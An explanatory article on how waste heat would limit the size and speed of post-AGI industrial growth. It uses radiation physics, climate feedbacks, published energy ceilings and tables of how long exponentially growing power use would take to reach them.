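# Waste heat and the speed of industrial and computational growth after AGI

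## Why energy use ends as heat, and why that matters for fast growth

Almost all the energy that factories, cars and computers use eventually turns into heat, called waste heat. Earth's only lasting way to lose heat is to radiate infrared light to space. Today's waste heat warms the planet very little, but it would matter far more if the economy grew hundreds or thousands of times larger. Some AI forecasters expect such growth to begin soon after what they call artificial general intelligence (AGI), the point at which machines can do nearly all the work that people do.

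Suppose an economy of AI systems and robots did double every few months. Whether heat would stop it, slow it or make no real difference depends on how much power it can use before it overheats its surroundings, and on how quickly it can build a copy of itself, including the cooling equipment the copy needs. These limits are separate, and the economy could reach either one while still far from the other.

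### What forecasters mean by fast growth

An industrial explosion is rapid growth of physical production once AI-run factories and robots can build more of themselves. The main reason to expect one, given in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026), is that an economy that can manufacture its own workers can put most of its output into expansion. Today, a country that builds extra factories has no extra workers to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. Forecast doubling times range from a few weeks to about a year. The shortest apply only to the energy system, and it is unclear whether robots and chip factories could grow as fast.

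Economists measure explosive growth in money. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, count a year as explosive if world output exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. They use the earlier peak to exclude recoveries from disasters. Growth of 30 percent a year doubles output in about 2.6 years, so an industry that doubles every year is growing much faster than this threshold.

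A fast takeoff is a transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI within months or a few years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff in 2014 as the time between AGI and superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, finds both endpoints hard to define. She prefers to ask how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year. Under one common definition based on output, which appears in the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Heat matters more for some of these definitions than for others, because better software running on the same chips adds no heat, while new chips, power plants and factories do.

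Very few people have worked out what limits physics places on growth after AGI. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It could identify only one public analysis, Binder's work on energy production, that combined a detailed engineering design with explicit assumptions about AI labour.

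### Power, energy and where the joules go

Energy is an amount, measured in joules. Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. A 2,000-watt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 360,000 joules. A planet sheds heat continuously, so it can get rid of almost any quantity of heat if the heat arrives slowly enough. A heat limit is therefore a limit on power.

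World energy supply in 2025 was just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. That is an average of 19 terawatts, or 19 trillion watts. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses 633 exajoules, an average of 20 terawatts. Rounded to 20 terawatts, the world's supply is about 2,400 watts per person, roughly the power of an electric kettle running day and night.

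Energy statisticians often say that about two-thirds of this supply is wasted, meaning that it escapes as heat before doing anything useful, as in a car's exhaust. The remaining third becomes heat a little later. A moving car stirs the air into swirls, which break up into smaller swirls until friction within the air turns their motion into heat. Walls and furniture absorb lamplight and warm up. Inside a computer chip, current charges and discharges millions of tiny circuits, and the resistance of the wires and switches turns the energy into heat. The chip's output carries away almost none of that energy, so a chip that draws 700 watts gives off about 700 watts of heat.

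The physicist Tom Murphy told a reader of his blog, Do the Math, that he counted 100 percent of energy use as heat. He pointed out that a nail is hot after it has been hammered in. The exceptions he could think of were light beamed straight out to space and the energy used to lift things, such as when building a tower or hauling up ore, and he judged the lifting to be a very minor part of the total.

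Fast growth also enlarges another exception: some of the energy used to smelt ore stays in the metal as chemical energy until the metal corrodes or burns. Part 4 of Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), gives the energy needed to make a kilogram of aluminium as 76 megajoules with current processes, against a thermodynamic minimum of 29. For an entire stripped-down solar power system that he designed for rapid copying, the minimum is about a third of the energy spent. So an economy that devoted nearly all its power to making new equipment might store up to a third of its energy this way for a while, which would postpone a heat limit by less than one doubling of energy use.

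An economy can't avoid releasing heat by recycling it, either. Under the second law of thermodynamics, every real process produces entropy, the physical measure of disorder (Kümmel 2024, *Entropy and the Limits to Growth*). Heat can do work only while it flows from something hot to something colder, and the fraction that can become work is at most one minus the ratio of the colder temperature to the hotter, both in kelvin. (Kelvin degrees are the same size as Celsius degrees but start from absolute zero, so 300 K is 27 °C.) Cooling water at 350 K in surroundings at 300 K could yield at most 14 percent of its heat as work. That work would then turn into heat as well, so recycling gets more use out of each joule, but the joule must still eventually be released as heat.

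### How fast a warm surface sheds heat

In a vacuum there is no air or water to carry heat away, so radiation is the only way out. That is the position of a satellite, and also of Earth as a whole. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

power = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × area × temperature⁴

Power is in watts, area in square metres and temperature in kelvin. Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, on a scale from 0 to 1. Matt black paint is close to 1 and polished metal close to 0. The table is for a perfect emitter radiating from one side into empty space. A real surface also absorbs sunlight and infrared from whatever it faces, so its net heat loss is the power it radiates minus the power it absorbs.

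| Temperature | Watts per square metre | Area needed to shed one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 459 | 2,180,000 m² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 851 | 1,180,000 m² |
| 600 K (327 °C) | 7,350 | 136,000 m² |
| 1,000 K (727 °C) | 56,700 | 17,600 m² |
| 2,000 K (1,727 °C) | 907,000 | 1,100 m² |

The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so doubling the temperature multiplies the output by sixteen, and a rise of only 19 percent doubles it. Radiating away a gigawatt, about the output of one large power station, takes more than two square kilometres of radiator at room temperature, but an area smaller than a football pitch at 2,000 K.

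A machine that tolerates high temperatures can therefore shed a great deal of heat from a small surface. The surface of an inhabited planet has to stay close to its current temperature, so the planet cannot shed much more heat by getting hotter.

### What doubling does

A quantity grows exponentially when it takes the same time to double at every size. If the doubling time is *T*, the quantity grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t/T* in a time *t*. A world that starts at 20 terawatts and doubles its power use every three months would use 320 terawatts after a year and about 20,000 after two and a half years, which is ten doublings, or a factor of 1,024. Actual power use has been growing at about 2 percent a year, which gives a doubling time of 35 years. At that rate, ten doublings take 350 years.

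Each doubling also requires building as much capacity as already exists. World energy supply rose by about 10 exajoules in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*. Doubling it within a year would have required adding 600 exajoules, sixty times as much.

Waste heat rises with power use, which does not have to rise as fast as economic output. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) breaks growth in power use into population growth, plus growth in income per person, minus growth in output per unit of energy. For 1965 to 2020, that is 1.54 percent plus 1.73 percent minus 1.2 percent, or 2.07 percent a year. If efficiency kept improving by 1.2 percent a year and the population stayed level, income per person could rise at the same rate with no increase in power use. One of the paper's examples is television,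 which lets a single stage entertain far more people than a theatre can hold.

Efficiency gains could offset much less of the growth in an industrial explosion. Binder tracks physical output instead of GDP, because prices would lose their meaning once machines made everything, and his economy produces mainly machinery, materials, energy and factories. The best iron and aluminium plants already use at most about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, so perfecting them would offset at most about one doubling of output. Past efficiency gains were also too slow to help, since at 1.2 percent a year energy use per dollar takes 58 years to halve. Power use would therefore roughly keep pace with output in an economy that doubled its physical production every year. Computation is the main exception, because today's chips use far more energy than the physical minimum.

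### How large, and how fast

The heat ceiling is the highest steady power use whose heat a planet or machine can shed at an acceptable temperature, so it limits how large a system can get. The growth-rate bound is the fastest rate at which an industrial system can expand, however far it is from its heat ceiling.

A flask of algae shows the difference between how fast something grows and how large it can get. The fastest microalgae double about every two hours in good conditions. A thousand of them in a flask with enough light and nutrients for a billion would fill it after twenty doublings, or about forty hours, and then stop growing. A flask a thousand times bigger would keep the colony growing for only another twenty hours. The size of the flask and the speed at which cells divide are independent. Elephants on an empty continent, by contrast, breed slowly but have room to multiply for centuries.

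Algae show that some physical things can copy themselves in hours. But they are a poor guide to how fast an economy could grow, because an economy also has to generate electricity and carry energy across a country, which algae can't do.

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate the time until growing demand reaches a fixed limit as *t = k/r*, where *r* is the growth rate. For a limit on power, *k* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to today's use. Because of the logarithm, even a large error in the limit changes the time only a little, while halving the doubling time halves the wait. The Sun's entire output is about 19 trillion times what the world now uses, or 44 doublings. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that limit in 44 years, and one that doubled it every month would do so in less than four.

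An economy may not be able to grow that fast. Nachtrieb and Smith treat the growth rate as an input to their model, so the formula can be used to calculate when growth would reach a ceiling, but not whether such growth is possible. Answering that question requires a separate calculation of how long an industrial system takes to gather the energy and material for a copy of itself.

Heat also affects that calculation, because every new machine needs cooling equipment, which takes energy to make. Binder's minimal solar power system already includes some. A heat exchanger accounts for about a quarter of the energy used to build the system's power converters, and a steel cooler for about a tenth of the energy used to build its batteries. Together they account for only a few percent of the energy used to build the whole system, including a 1,000-kilometre transmission line. Coolers take little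 energy to make on Earth because air carries the heat away.

Abbot and Malani note that the waste-heat limit would be moot for a civilisation that had spread beyond Earth, since its heat would no longer end up on Earth's surface. That is correct for the planet's limit, but a factory in orbit still has to get rid of its own heat, and without air to carry the heat away it must build radiators. Moving into space therefore raises the limit enormously but may also lengthen the doubling time.

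## How much power Earth can use before it overheats

Earth sheds extra heat only by getting warmer, so the limit on power use depends on how much more heat it radiates per degree of warming and how much warming its inhabitants will accept. Each degree of warming increases the heat Earth radiates by about 600 terawatts, thirty times the world's current power use. The amount of warming to accept is a choice, and machines that don't need a habitable climate would choose differently from people.

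### Watts per degree

About 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth. Clouds, air, ice and bright ground reflect 30 percent of it, and the planet absorbs the rest, about 120,000 terawatts. Earth radiates almost exactly the same amount back to space as infrared. Averaged over Earth's 510 million square kilometres, this outgoing flow is 239 watts per square metre, according to *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the sixth assessment by the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science.

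Suppose fusion plants begin to release extra heat at a steady rate. The surface warms until the outgoing flow has risen by the same amount. The climate feedback parameter is the extra heat Earth radiates per degree of surface warming, and Forster and colleagues put it at 1.16 watts per square metre. So:

warming = added power ÷ (Earth's area × climate feedback parameter)

Earth's area is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Multiplying it by 1.16 gives 5.9 × 10¹⁴ watts per degree, or roughly 600 terawatts per degree. The IPCC chapter's very likely range for the parameter, 0.51 to 1.81, gives 260 to 920 terawatts per degree.

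The world now uses 20 terawatts of power, which adds 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface and warms the planet by about 0.03 °C. Greenhouse gases and other human influences on the climate added 2.72 watts per square metre between 1750 and 2019. Matching that with waste heat would take 1,400 terawatts of power use, seventy times today's level.

The figure of 600 terawatts is most accurate for the first few degrees of warming. Forster and colleagues expect the feedback parameter to shrink as the planet warms, so each further degree would take fewer watts than the one before. The figure also applies only to the eventual warming, which is delayed because the ocean absorbs most of the heat at first. The ocean took up 91 percent of the heat that built up on Earth between 1971 and 2018.

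### Why published estimates disagree

Using the IPCC's feedback parameter, waste heat equal to 1 percent of sunlight would warm Earth by 2.9 °C. The Stefan-Boltzmann law alone gives only 0.7 °C, because a surface needs to be 0.25 percent hotter to radiate 1 percent more. Earth's average surface temperature is 288 K, and 0.25 percent of that is 0.7 K.

Part of this fourfold gap comes from a mistake about what the 1 percent refers to. One percent of the sunlight reaching Earth is 1,700 terawatts. Earth absorbs and re-radiates only 70 percent of the sunlight that reaches it, so 1,700 terawatts is 1.4 percent of what it radiates, and the bare calculation should give 1.0 °C of warming.

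The remaining factor of 2.8 comes from the climate's response to warming. If the surface and atmosphere warmed evenly and nothing else changed, Earth would radiate an extra 3.22 watts per square metre for each degree. But warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas. The added vapour and changes in how temperature falls with height together cancel 1.30 of those watts. Changes in clouds cancel about 0.42 more, with a wide margin of error. A further 0.34 is lost mostly because melting snow and sea ice expose darker ground and water, which leaves a net increase of 1.16 watts per square metre for each degree.

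The bare calculation is right for a surface with no air, water or ice, such as a radiator in orbit or a factory on the Moon. For a few degrees of warming on Earth, 600 terawatts per degree is the better figure.

The choice greatly affects the best-known attempt to derive an economic limit from waste heat. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, assumed that growth would stop once the world was 7 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. At around that point, some regions would have periods with a wet-bulb temperature above 35 °C. Wet-bulb temperature is what a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth shows, and above 35 °C sweating no longer cools the human body. Greenhouse gases cause 2 °C of the warming in their good case and 5 °C in their bad one, leaving 5 °C or 2 °C for waste heat.

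They converted those degrees into watts with a simple model in which heat equal to 1 percent of incoming sunlight warms the surface by 1.14 °C, or about 1,500 terawatts per degree. The model holds the optical properties of the air and ground fixed, so it leaves out the feedbacks above. They then converted watts into economic output. From 1960 to 2015, world output rose roughly as energy use to the power of 1.48, which means that a tenfold increase in energy use would correspond to about a thirtyfold increase in output.

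Hein and Rudelle found that with unlimited fusion or satellite power, the economy could grow to 7,003 times its 2017 size in the good case and 1,784 times in the bad one. If renewable sources on Earth supplied all the energy, the limits would be 14 times in the good case and 1.3 times in the bad one. Using the IPCC's feedback parameter in the same formula cuts the 7,003 to about 1,800, whereas the least favourable version of the model that Hein and Rudelle tested reduced it only to 4,523.

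The conversion to money is less certain than the conversion to watts, because it extrapolates from 55 years of data to an economy using about 400 times as much energy. In an industrial explosion, output would roughly keep pace with power use, so the factor of 400 is a better guide to output than the 7,003.

Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, wanted to know how many microscopic robots could operate on Earth at once. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), he set the planet's maximum power use, which he called the "hypsithermal limit", at 1,000 terawatts, calling this "a fairly liberal estimate". He chose the number, without deriving it, to fall between the roughly 100 terawatts that the world's vegetation gives off and the 2,000 terawatts of human heat that climatologists had speculated might melt the polar ice caps. Divided among ten billion people, the limit allows 100 kilowatts each,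 enough to run about 10 kilograms of his robots. He added that the public might insist on a limit nearer 10 terawatts, roughly the world's energy use at the time.

Some researchers studying how long technological civilisations can last have used much higher limits. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) uses the rule of thumb that direct heating stops being negligible at about a tenth of absorbed sunlight, or 10,000 terawatts. The table shows the eventual warming at each ceiling, assuming 590 terawatts per degree.

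| Ceiling | Extra heat (terawatts) | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas, strict option | 10 | 0.02 °C |
| Freitas, main estimate | 1,000 | 1.7 °C |
| Hein and Rudelle, 2 °C left for waste heat | 3,000 | 5 °C |
| Hein and Rudelle, 5 °C left for waste heat | 7,500 | 13 °C |
| Mullan and Haqq-Misra | 10,000 | 17 °C |

The warming figures in the lower rows are probably too low, because the feedback parameter shrinks as Earth warms. Freitas's rough guess is still close to the limit a government would choose today if it wanted to keep waste heat from adding more than 2 °C of warming.

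### Sunlight collected on Earth

These ceilings apply to heat that would not otherwise have been on Earth. Fission, fusion and fossil fuels release energy stored in atomic nuclei or buried carbon. Power beamed down from satellites also counts, because the sunlight that produced it would have missed the planet. Solar panels, wind turbines and dams draw on sunlight that Earth already receives. Asimov Press's *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* points out that nearly all sunlight captured on Earth ends up as heat anyway. Hein and Rudelle therefore count no added heat from renewable energy.

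That is correct only where a panel reflects as much sunlight as the ground beneath it did. A surface's albedo is the fraction of sunlight it reflects, and most panels have a lower albedo than the ground they cover. Measurements of the difference vary more than tenfold. Xu and colleagues found an average drop of 0.016 in satellite data for 116 solar sites, according to the review *A mosaic of microclimates*, which also cites a drop from 0.31 to 0.20 in an Arizona desert. *Photovoltaic fields largely outperform afforestation efficiency in global climate change mitigation strategies* describes a dryland site where albedo fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Many of the sunniest places have very bright ground. *Evaluation of MODIS-derived estimates of the albedo over the Atacama Desert* gives average albedos above 0.35 for the Sahara and Arabia, and 0.15 to 0.35 for other dry regions.

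Binder estimates that his minimal solar system would produce 6,000 terawatts if it covered all the world's land, so covering a tenth would produce 600 terawatts. Air and clouds mask much of the change in surface albedo, and Forster and colleagues estimate that the planet's albedo changes by only about a third as much. With average incoming sunlight of 340 watts per square metre, a drop of 0.1 in surface albedo adds 340 × 0.1 ÷ 3, or about 11 watts per square metre of panel. That makes 170 terawatts in total, which would warm the planet by 0.3 °C. Fusion plants producing the same 600 terawatts would warm it by 1 °C.

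The warming would be about 0.05 °C with the satellite average of 0.016, and 0.6 °C with the dryland drop of 0.21. Desert skies are clearer than average, so the effect there could be nearly twice as large, and panels on the palest sand might heat the planet almost as much as fusion would. Putting panels on dark ground, or making them more reflective in the infrared wavelengths they cannot use, would reduce the warming. *Can global-scale installation of photovoltaics warm earth?* (2025) modelled panels on up to 5 percent of Earth's surface, about a sixth of the land area, and concluded that sufficiently reflective ones could cool the planet.

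Climate models sometimes show ordinary panels cooling the ground as well. Samanta and Rehfeld (2026), in *Simulating Climate Responses to Large-Scale Photovoltaic Deployment with PlaSim*, varied the share of land under panels and found that inefficient panels warmed the surface while highly efficient ones cooled it. An efficient panel can cool its own site because the electricity carries energy away. That energy becomes heat wherever the factories are, so moving it doesn't cool the planet as a whole. Higher efficiency helps the planet mainly because panels darken less ground per watt.

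Solar farms on this scale would also change where rain falls. *Impacts of Large-Scale Sahara Photovoltaic Solar Farms on Global Climate* used an Earth-system model and found that darkening the Sahara would bring more rain to the desert but also redistribute rainfall far beyond Africa, which could offset that gain.

Covering all land with solar panels would supply 6,000 terawatts, about 300 times present energy use, and warm the planet by about 3 °C if the panels lowered the land's albedo by 0.1. It would also leave no room for farms or forests. Only energy sources that need little land could supply much more, and all the power they produced would count toward the heat limit.

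### How much heat one region can release

Industry is concentrated in certain regions, so some places would overheat long before the planet as a whole did. Flanner (2009), in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*, mapped the heat from non-renewable energy use. In 2005 it averaged 0.028 watts per square metre worldwide, 0.39 over the continental United States, 0.68 over western Europe and 4.2 in the Netherlands. According to *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a page from the American atmospheric research consortium UCAR, the regional figures are up to 40 percent of the local effect of carbon dioxide.

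Waste heat warms the places where energy is used several times more than it warms the planet on average. In climate-model runs, Flanner found significant warming in grid cells that released more than 3 watts per square metre. His scenario for 2100 had a world average of 0.19 watts per square metre, or about 100 terawatts in total. At 600 terawatts per degree, that would warm the planet by less than 0.2 °C, but whole continents warmed by 0.4 to 0.9 °C in the model.

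How much one zone can release depends mainly on the wind, which carries the heat away. Air warms as it crosses the zone, by roughly:

warming = heat per square metre × width of zone ÷ (depth of mixed air × wind speed × heat capacity of air)

Warming a cubic metre of air near the ground by 1 °C takes about 1,200 joules. Assuming a wind of 5 metres per second and heat that mixes through the lowest kilometre of air, a city-sized zone 30 kilometres across could release 100 watts per square metre, or 90 gigawatts in all, and warm the air leaving it by 0.5 °C. A country-sized zone 1,000 kilometres across with the same heat per square metre would release 100 terawatts and warm the air by 17 °C. To keep the warming to 3 °C, the larger zone would have to release less than about 18 terawatts, slightly less than the whole world uses today.

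The country-sized figure is pessimistic, since strong heating makes air rise and mix through a layer perhaps several times deeper. Whatever the exact depth, the power a zone can release for a given warming grows with its width, not its area, so many small industrial zones separated by open country can release far more heat than one large zone of the same total area. Coastal sites have a further advantage, because seawater can absorb heat and pass it to the air over a much wider area.

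Even if industry spread 600 terawatts of waste heat over a tenth of the land, the average would be 40 watts per square metre, more than ten times the level at which Flanner found significant local warming. Solar farms also heat their surroundings at night. Barron-Gafford, Minor and colleagues (2016), in *The Photovoltaic Heat Island Effect*, found that the air over a solar plant was regularly 3 to 4 °C warmer than over nearby wild land.

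### Raising the ceiling

A civilisation could use more power at the same temperature by cutting other sources of warming. The carbon dioxide that people had added by 2019 traps 2.16 watts per square metre, so removing it would allow another 1,100 terawatts of waste heat. Hein and Rudelle doubt that such removal is practical, because they estimate that lowering the temperature by even a fraction of a degree would take at least a century of work on a massive scale. However, their estimate assumes an industry of roughly today's size, and an economy large enough to have a waste-heat problem would have far more machinery for removing carbon dioxide.

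Reflecting sunlight is quicker. Aircraft could spread sulphate particles in the upper atmosphere with existing technology, but Hein and Rudelle list high maintenance costs, side effects that are hard to predict and possibly irreversible climate changes as drawbacks. Mirrors in space would be easier to control but far harder to build. Hein and Rudelle cite an estimate that blocking 2 percent of sunlight would take about 10 million tonnes of mirrors, roughly the mass of a hundred large aircraft carriers.

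They count the full 2 percent of incoming sunlight that such a shade blocks as room for waste heat, which in their formula triples the largest possible economy if greenhouse gases have already warmed the world by 5 °C. But Earth would have reflected 30 percent of the blocked light anyway, so the added room is closer to 2,400 terawatts than their 3,400. Even so, the shade would weigh only about 4 grams per kilowatt of waste heat it offsets. If an economy could make and launch 10 million tonnes of thin mirrors, the sunshade would cost little compared with the power plants whose heat it offsets.

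Freitas rejected sunscreens in 1999 because he thought they would devastate photosynthesis without significantly reducing the heat at the surface. Blocking sunlight does reduce the heat the planet has to shed, and his objection is overstated for a shade that dims the Sun by 2 percent. The objection is stronger for larger shades. A shade would have to block half the Sun's light to offset 60,000 terawatts of waste heat, and nearly all of it to offset 120,000, so little would grow even though the average temperature would stay the same.

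A shade also doesn't solve local overheating, because it dims the whole planet while industry heats particular places. It reduces the output of solar panels on the ground. The economy would depend on it permanently, because the warming it had offset would return if the mirrors failed while the machines kept running.

### If nobody protects the climate

An economy of machines might not need a climate in which crops can grow. Nachtrieb and Smith set their upper limit, the "Kelvin limit", at the point where waste heat raises Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water. They use the Stefan-Boltzmann law alone, under which a surface radiates 2.8 times as much heat at 373 K as at today's 288 K. Reaching 373 K would take about 220,000 terawatts of added heat, or 11,000 times present energy use.

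Earth would lose its oceans well before that. A hotter surface puts more water vapour into the air, and the vapour blocks the additional infrared. Climate physicists calculate that an atmosphere full of water vapour can radiate only around 300 watts per square metre, however hot the surface is. That is about 60 watts more than Earth radiates today, so if sunlight stayed the same, roughly 30,000 terawatts of added heat would be enough to start a runaway greenhouse, in which the oceans eventually evaporate. Earth would begin losing water to space earlier, at a surface temperature of about 340 K according to Hein and Rudelle.

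Heat could still determine how fast such an economy grows. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) considered self-replicating machines that consume the living world. Rebuilding living matter into machines takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram, and the waste heat would warm the planet as the machines spread. He calculated that replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would need around 20 months to consume the living world, and that faster ones would run hotter and so be easier to detect.

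Without air or water, Earth would radiate heat like the bare radiator in the simple calculation. Freitas found that an airless Earth could stay at today's 288 K with 20,000 terawatts of added heat, or 200,000 terawatts if a perfect mirror blocked all sunlight. The mirrored Earth could shed about 560,000 terawatts at 373 K and 3.7 million at 600 K, so the limit for a planet of machines would depend mostly on how hot the machines could run.

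## How soon a fast-growing economy would reach Earth's ceiling

Power use would have to double about five times to go from today's 20 terawatts to the 600 that would eventually warm Earth by 1 °C. That would take a little over a century at 3 percent growth a year, five years if power use doubled every year, and five months if it doubled every month.

### Centuries, at ordinary growth rates

Scientists have made this kind of calculation since the 1960s. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that heat from human activity would rival the energy arriving from the Sun in less than 200 years if energy use kept growing at the pace of the time (quoted in Balbi and Lingam 2025, *Waste Heat and Habitability*).

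Tom Murphy made the best-known version of this calculation on his blog Do the Math in 2011. He started from 12 terawatts and assumed growth of 2.3 percent a year, chosen because it multiplies energy use by ten every century. After 275 years, demand would exceed what solar panels covering all the world's land could supply at 20 percent efficiency. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), he repeated the exercise from 18 terawatts and found that Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He added the growing heat to the sunlight Earth absorbs, used the Stefan-Boltzmann law to find the temperature at which Earth could radiate the total, and then added a fixed 33 °C for the greenhouse effect. A fixed addition leaves out the extra water vapour in warmer air, so his date is too late. If every 600 terawatts of heat warms Earth by 1 °C, the same growth would cause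 1 °C of warming in about 150 years.

Murphy meant this to show that energy use cannot keep growing as it has, not to forecast its growth. He called his assumptions "deeply flawed" and said that this was the point. He thinks it implausible that the economy will ever grow large enough for waste heat to matter, and expects energy use to peak, possibly within decades, because population growth will slow and the fossil fuels that made past growth possible will run down. Neither reason applies well to an industrial explosion, in which robots would supply the labour and solar or fusion plants could supply the energy.

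Balbi and Lingam asked how long a planet can stay habitable while a technological species on it keeps using more energy. They assumed that all the energy becomes heat, and that energy use grows at a constant 1, 2 or 3 percent a year from its 1800 level of about 0.7 terawatts. They considered two dangerous levels of warming: 6 °C, which one set of ecological simulations linked to a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and 42 °C, at which an Earth-like planet would begin losing its water to space.

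In their formula, 6 °C of warming takes about 10,000 terawatts. Energy use growing 1 percent a year from 1800 would reach that level after about 960 years, or after about 480 years at 2 percent. Reaching the 42 °C threshold would take nearly 1,200 years at 1 percent. Energy use has already grown about thirtyfold since 1800, so at 1 percent growth it would reach 10,000 terawatts about 620 years from today. The two researchers acknowledge that the formula leaves out climate feedbacks. With feedbacks included, 6 °C of warming would take only about 3,600 terawatts, but at 1 percent growth this shortens the wait from today only to about 520 years.

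Balbi and Lingam describe their model as a simple one that captures the main trends. They do not conclude that civilisations must destroy themselves, because a species could instead stop increasing its energy use, move its industry into space or use sunshades.

### Years or months, at the growth rates AI forecasters discuss

The table shows how long power use would take to grow from today's 20 terawatts to several higher levels. The 30 percent column applies the usual threshold for explosive growth to power use.

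| Power use (terawatts) | Eventual effect | 3 percent a year | 30 percent a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 °C of warming | 115 years | 13 years | 4.9 years | 4.9 months |
| 1,000 | 1.7 °C | 130 years | 15 years | 5.6 years | 5.6 months |
| 10,000 | 17 °C or more | 210 years | 24 years | 9 years | 9 months |
| 30,000 | Runaway greenhouse | 250 years | 28 years | 11 years | 11 months |
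| 220,000 | 100 °C at the surface, in the simplest formula | 310 years | 35 years | 13 years | 13 months |

Whether factories and power plants could multiply this fast is a separate question. If they could, the choice of ceiling would have little effect on when the economy reached it. Raising the ceiling from 1,000 to 10,000 terawatts would add 78 years at 3 percent annual growth but only about three months at monthly doubling. Any debate over how much warming to accept would have to happen before the growth began.

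A fast-growing economy would reach Earth's ceiling before it ran out of fuel. Fusion plants could run on deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen in seawater, and Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans hold enough to release 16 trillion exajoules. In their model, an economy that increased its energy use by 15 percent a year would use up the deuterium in about 147 years. If energy use doubled every year, the deuterium would last about 34 years, more than twice as long as the time needed to reach the last row of the table.

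### How the ocean delays the warming

The table gives the time at which power use reaches each level, but the warming comes later because the ocean has to heat up first. A standard way to estimate the delay is to treat Earth as two layers, with the air, the land and roughly the top 77 metres of the ocean above and the deep ocean below. Goessling, Rackow and Jung (2024), in *Recent global temperature surge amplified by record-low planetary albedo*, used such a model to explain the unusual warmth of 2023, with values averaged over 15 climate models. The upper layer responds in about 4 years and the deep ocean in about 219.

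What follows is a derivation from their equations, not a result they published. Suppose waste heat, *F* watts per square metre, grows at a constant rate *g*. After a while the warming, *T*, grows at the same rate. The heat then goes to two places. Earth radiates part of it to space, equal to the climate feedback parameter times *T*. The rest warms the planet, and each year that takes the planet's heat capacity times *g* times *T*. So:

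warming = waste heat ÷ (feedback parameter + heat capacity × *g*)

If growth were very slow, the second term would vanish and warming would keep up with the heat. In *Origin and Limits of Invariant Warming Patterns in Climate Models*, Giani, Fiore and colleagues (2024) derived a formula of the same form for each region of the planet.

For annual doubling, *g* is 0.693 per year. The upper layer's heat capacity is 7.3 watt-years per square metre per degree, so heating it takes 7.3 × 0.693, or 5.06 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. Another 0.73 watts leak into the deep ocean, which hardly warms on this timescale, and 1.13 watts, the model's feedback parameter, radiate to space. The total is 6.92 watts, so at any moment Earth has warmed by 1.13 ÷ 6.92, or about a sixth, of what its current power use will eventually cause.

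| Growth in power use | Share of eventual warming already visible | Extra doublings before a given warming appears |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 59 percent | 0.8 |
| 30 percent a year | 30 percent | 1.7 |
| Doubling every year | 16 percent | 2.6 |
| Doubling every month | 2 percent | 5.8 |

The last row is the least reliable, because heat would not have time to mix evenly through 77 metres of water in a month. *Analytical insights into the transient climate response* (Chtirkova, 2026) instead models the ocean as a continuous column through which heat spreads downwards. Applying exponential growth to that model gives 17 percent for annual doubling, almost the same as the two-layer model, but 6 percent for monthly doubling. With monthly doubling, the warming would therefore be delayed by about four doublings instead of six.

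Suppose an economy doubling every year stopped growing once waste heat had warmed the world by 1 °C. It would reach that point after seven and a half years, when its power use was about 3,500 terawatts. If it held its power use at that level, the world would keep warming, to about 3.5 °C within ten years and about 6 °C over the following centuries. To keep the eventual warming to 1 °C, the economy would have to stop growing after five years, at about 600 terawatts, when only about 0.16 °C had appeared. That would be hard to pick out of the temperature record, since Goessling and colleagues estimate that El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, added 0.07 °C in 2023 alone. But a government could calculate the eventual warming from energy statistics without waiting for it to appear.

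Because of the delay, an economy could also exceed its ceiling briefly, perhaps while it moved industry into space. Waste heat stops as soon as the machines do, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. In the two-layer model, running at 6,000 terawatts for one year and then switching off would warm the surface by about 1.4 °C, and most of that warming would fade within a decade. Running at 6,000 terawatts permanently would eventually warm it by about 10 °C.

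The delay would help people on land less than the global average implies. Giani and colleagues use a simplified planet with three regions, in which land has a response time of 1.5 years, low-latitude oceans 9.5 years and high-latitude oceans 280 years. With annual doubling, land would show about half of its eventual warming at any moment, and the high-latitude oceans less than 1 percent. The true share for land is probably somewhat lower, because this simple version ignores the winds that would carry some of the land's heat out to sea. However, industry would also release most of its heat on land.

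### Recent claims about AI and heat

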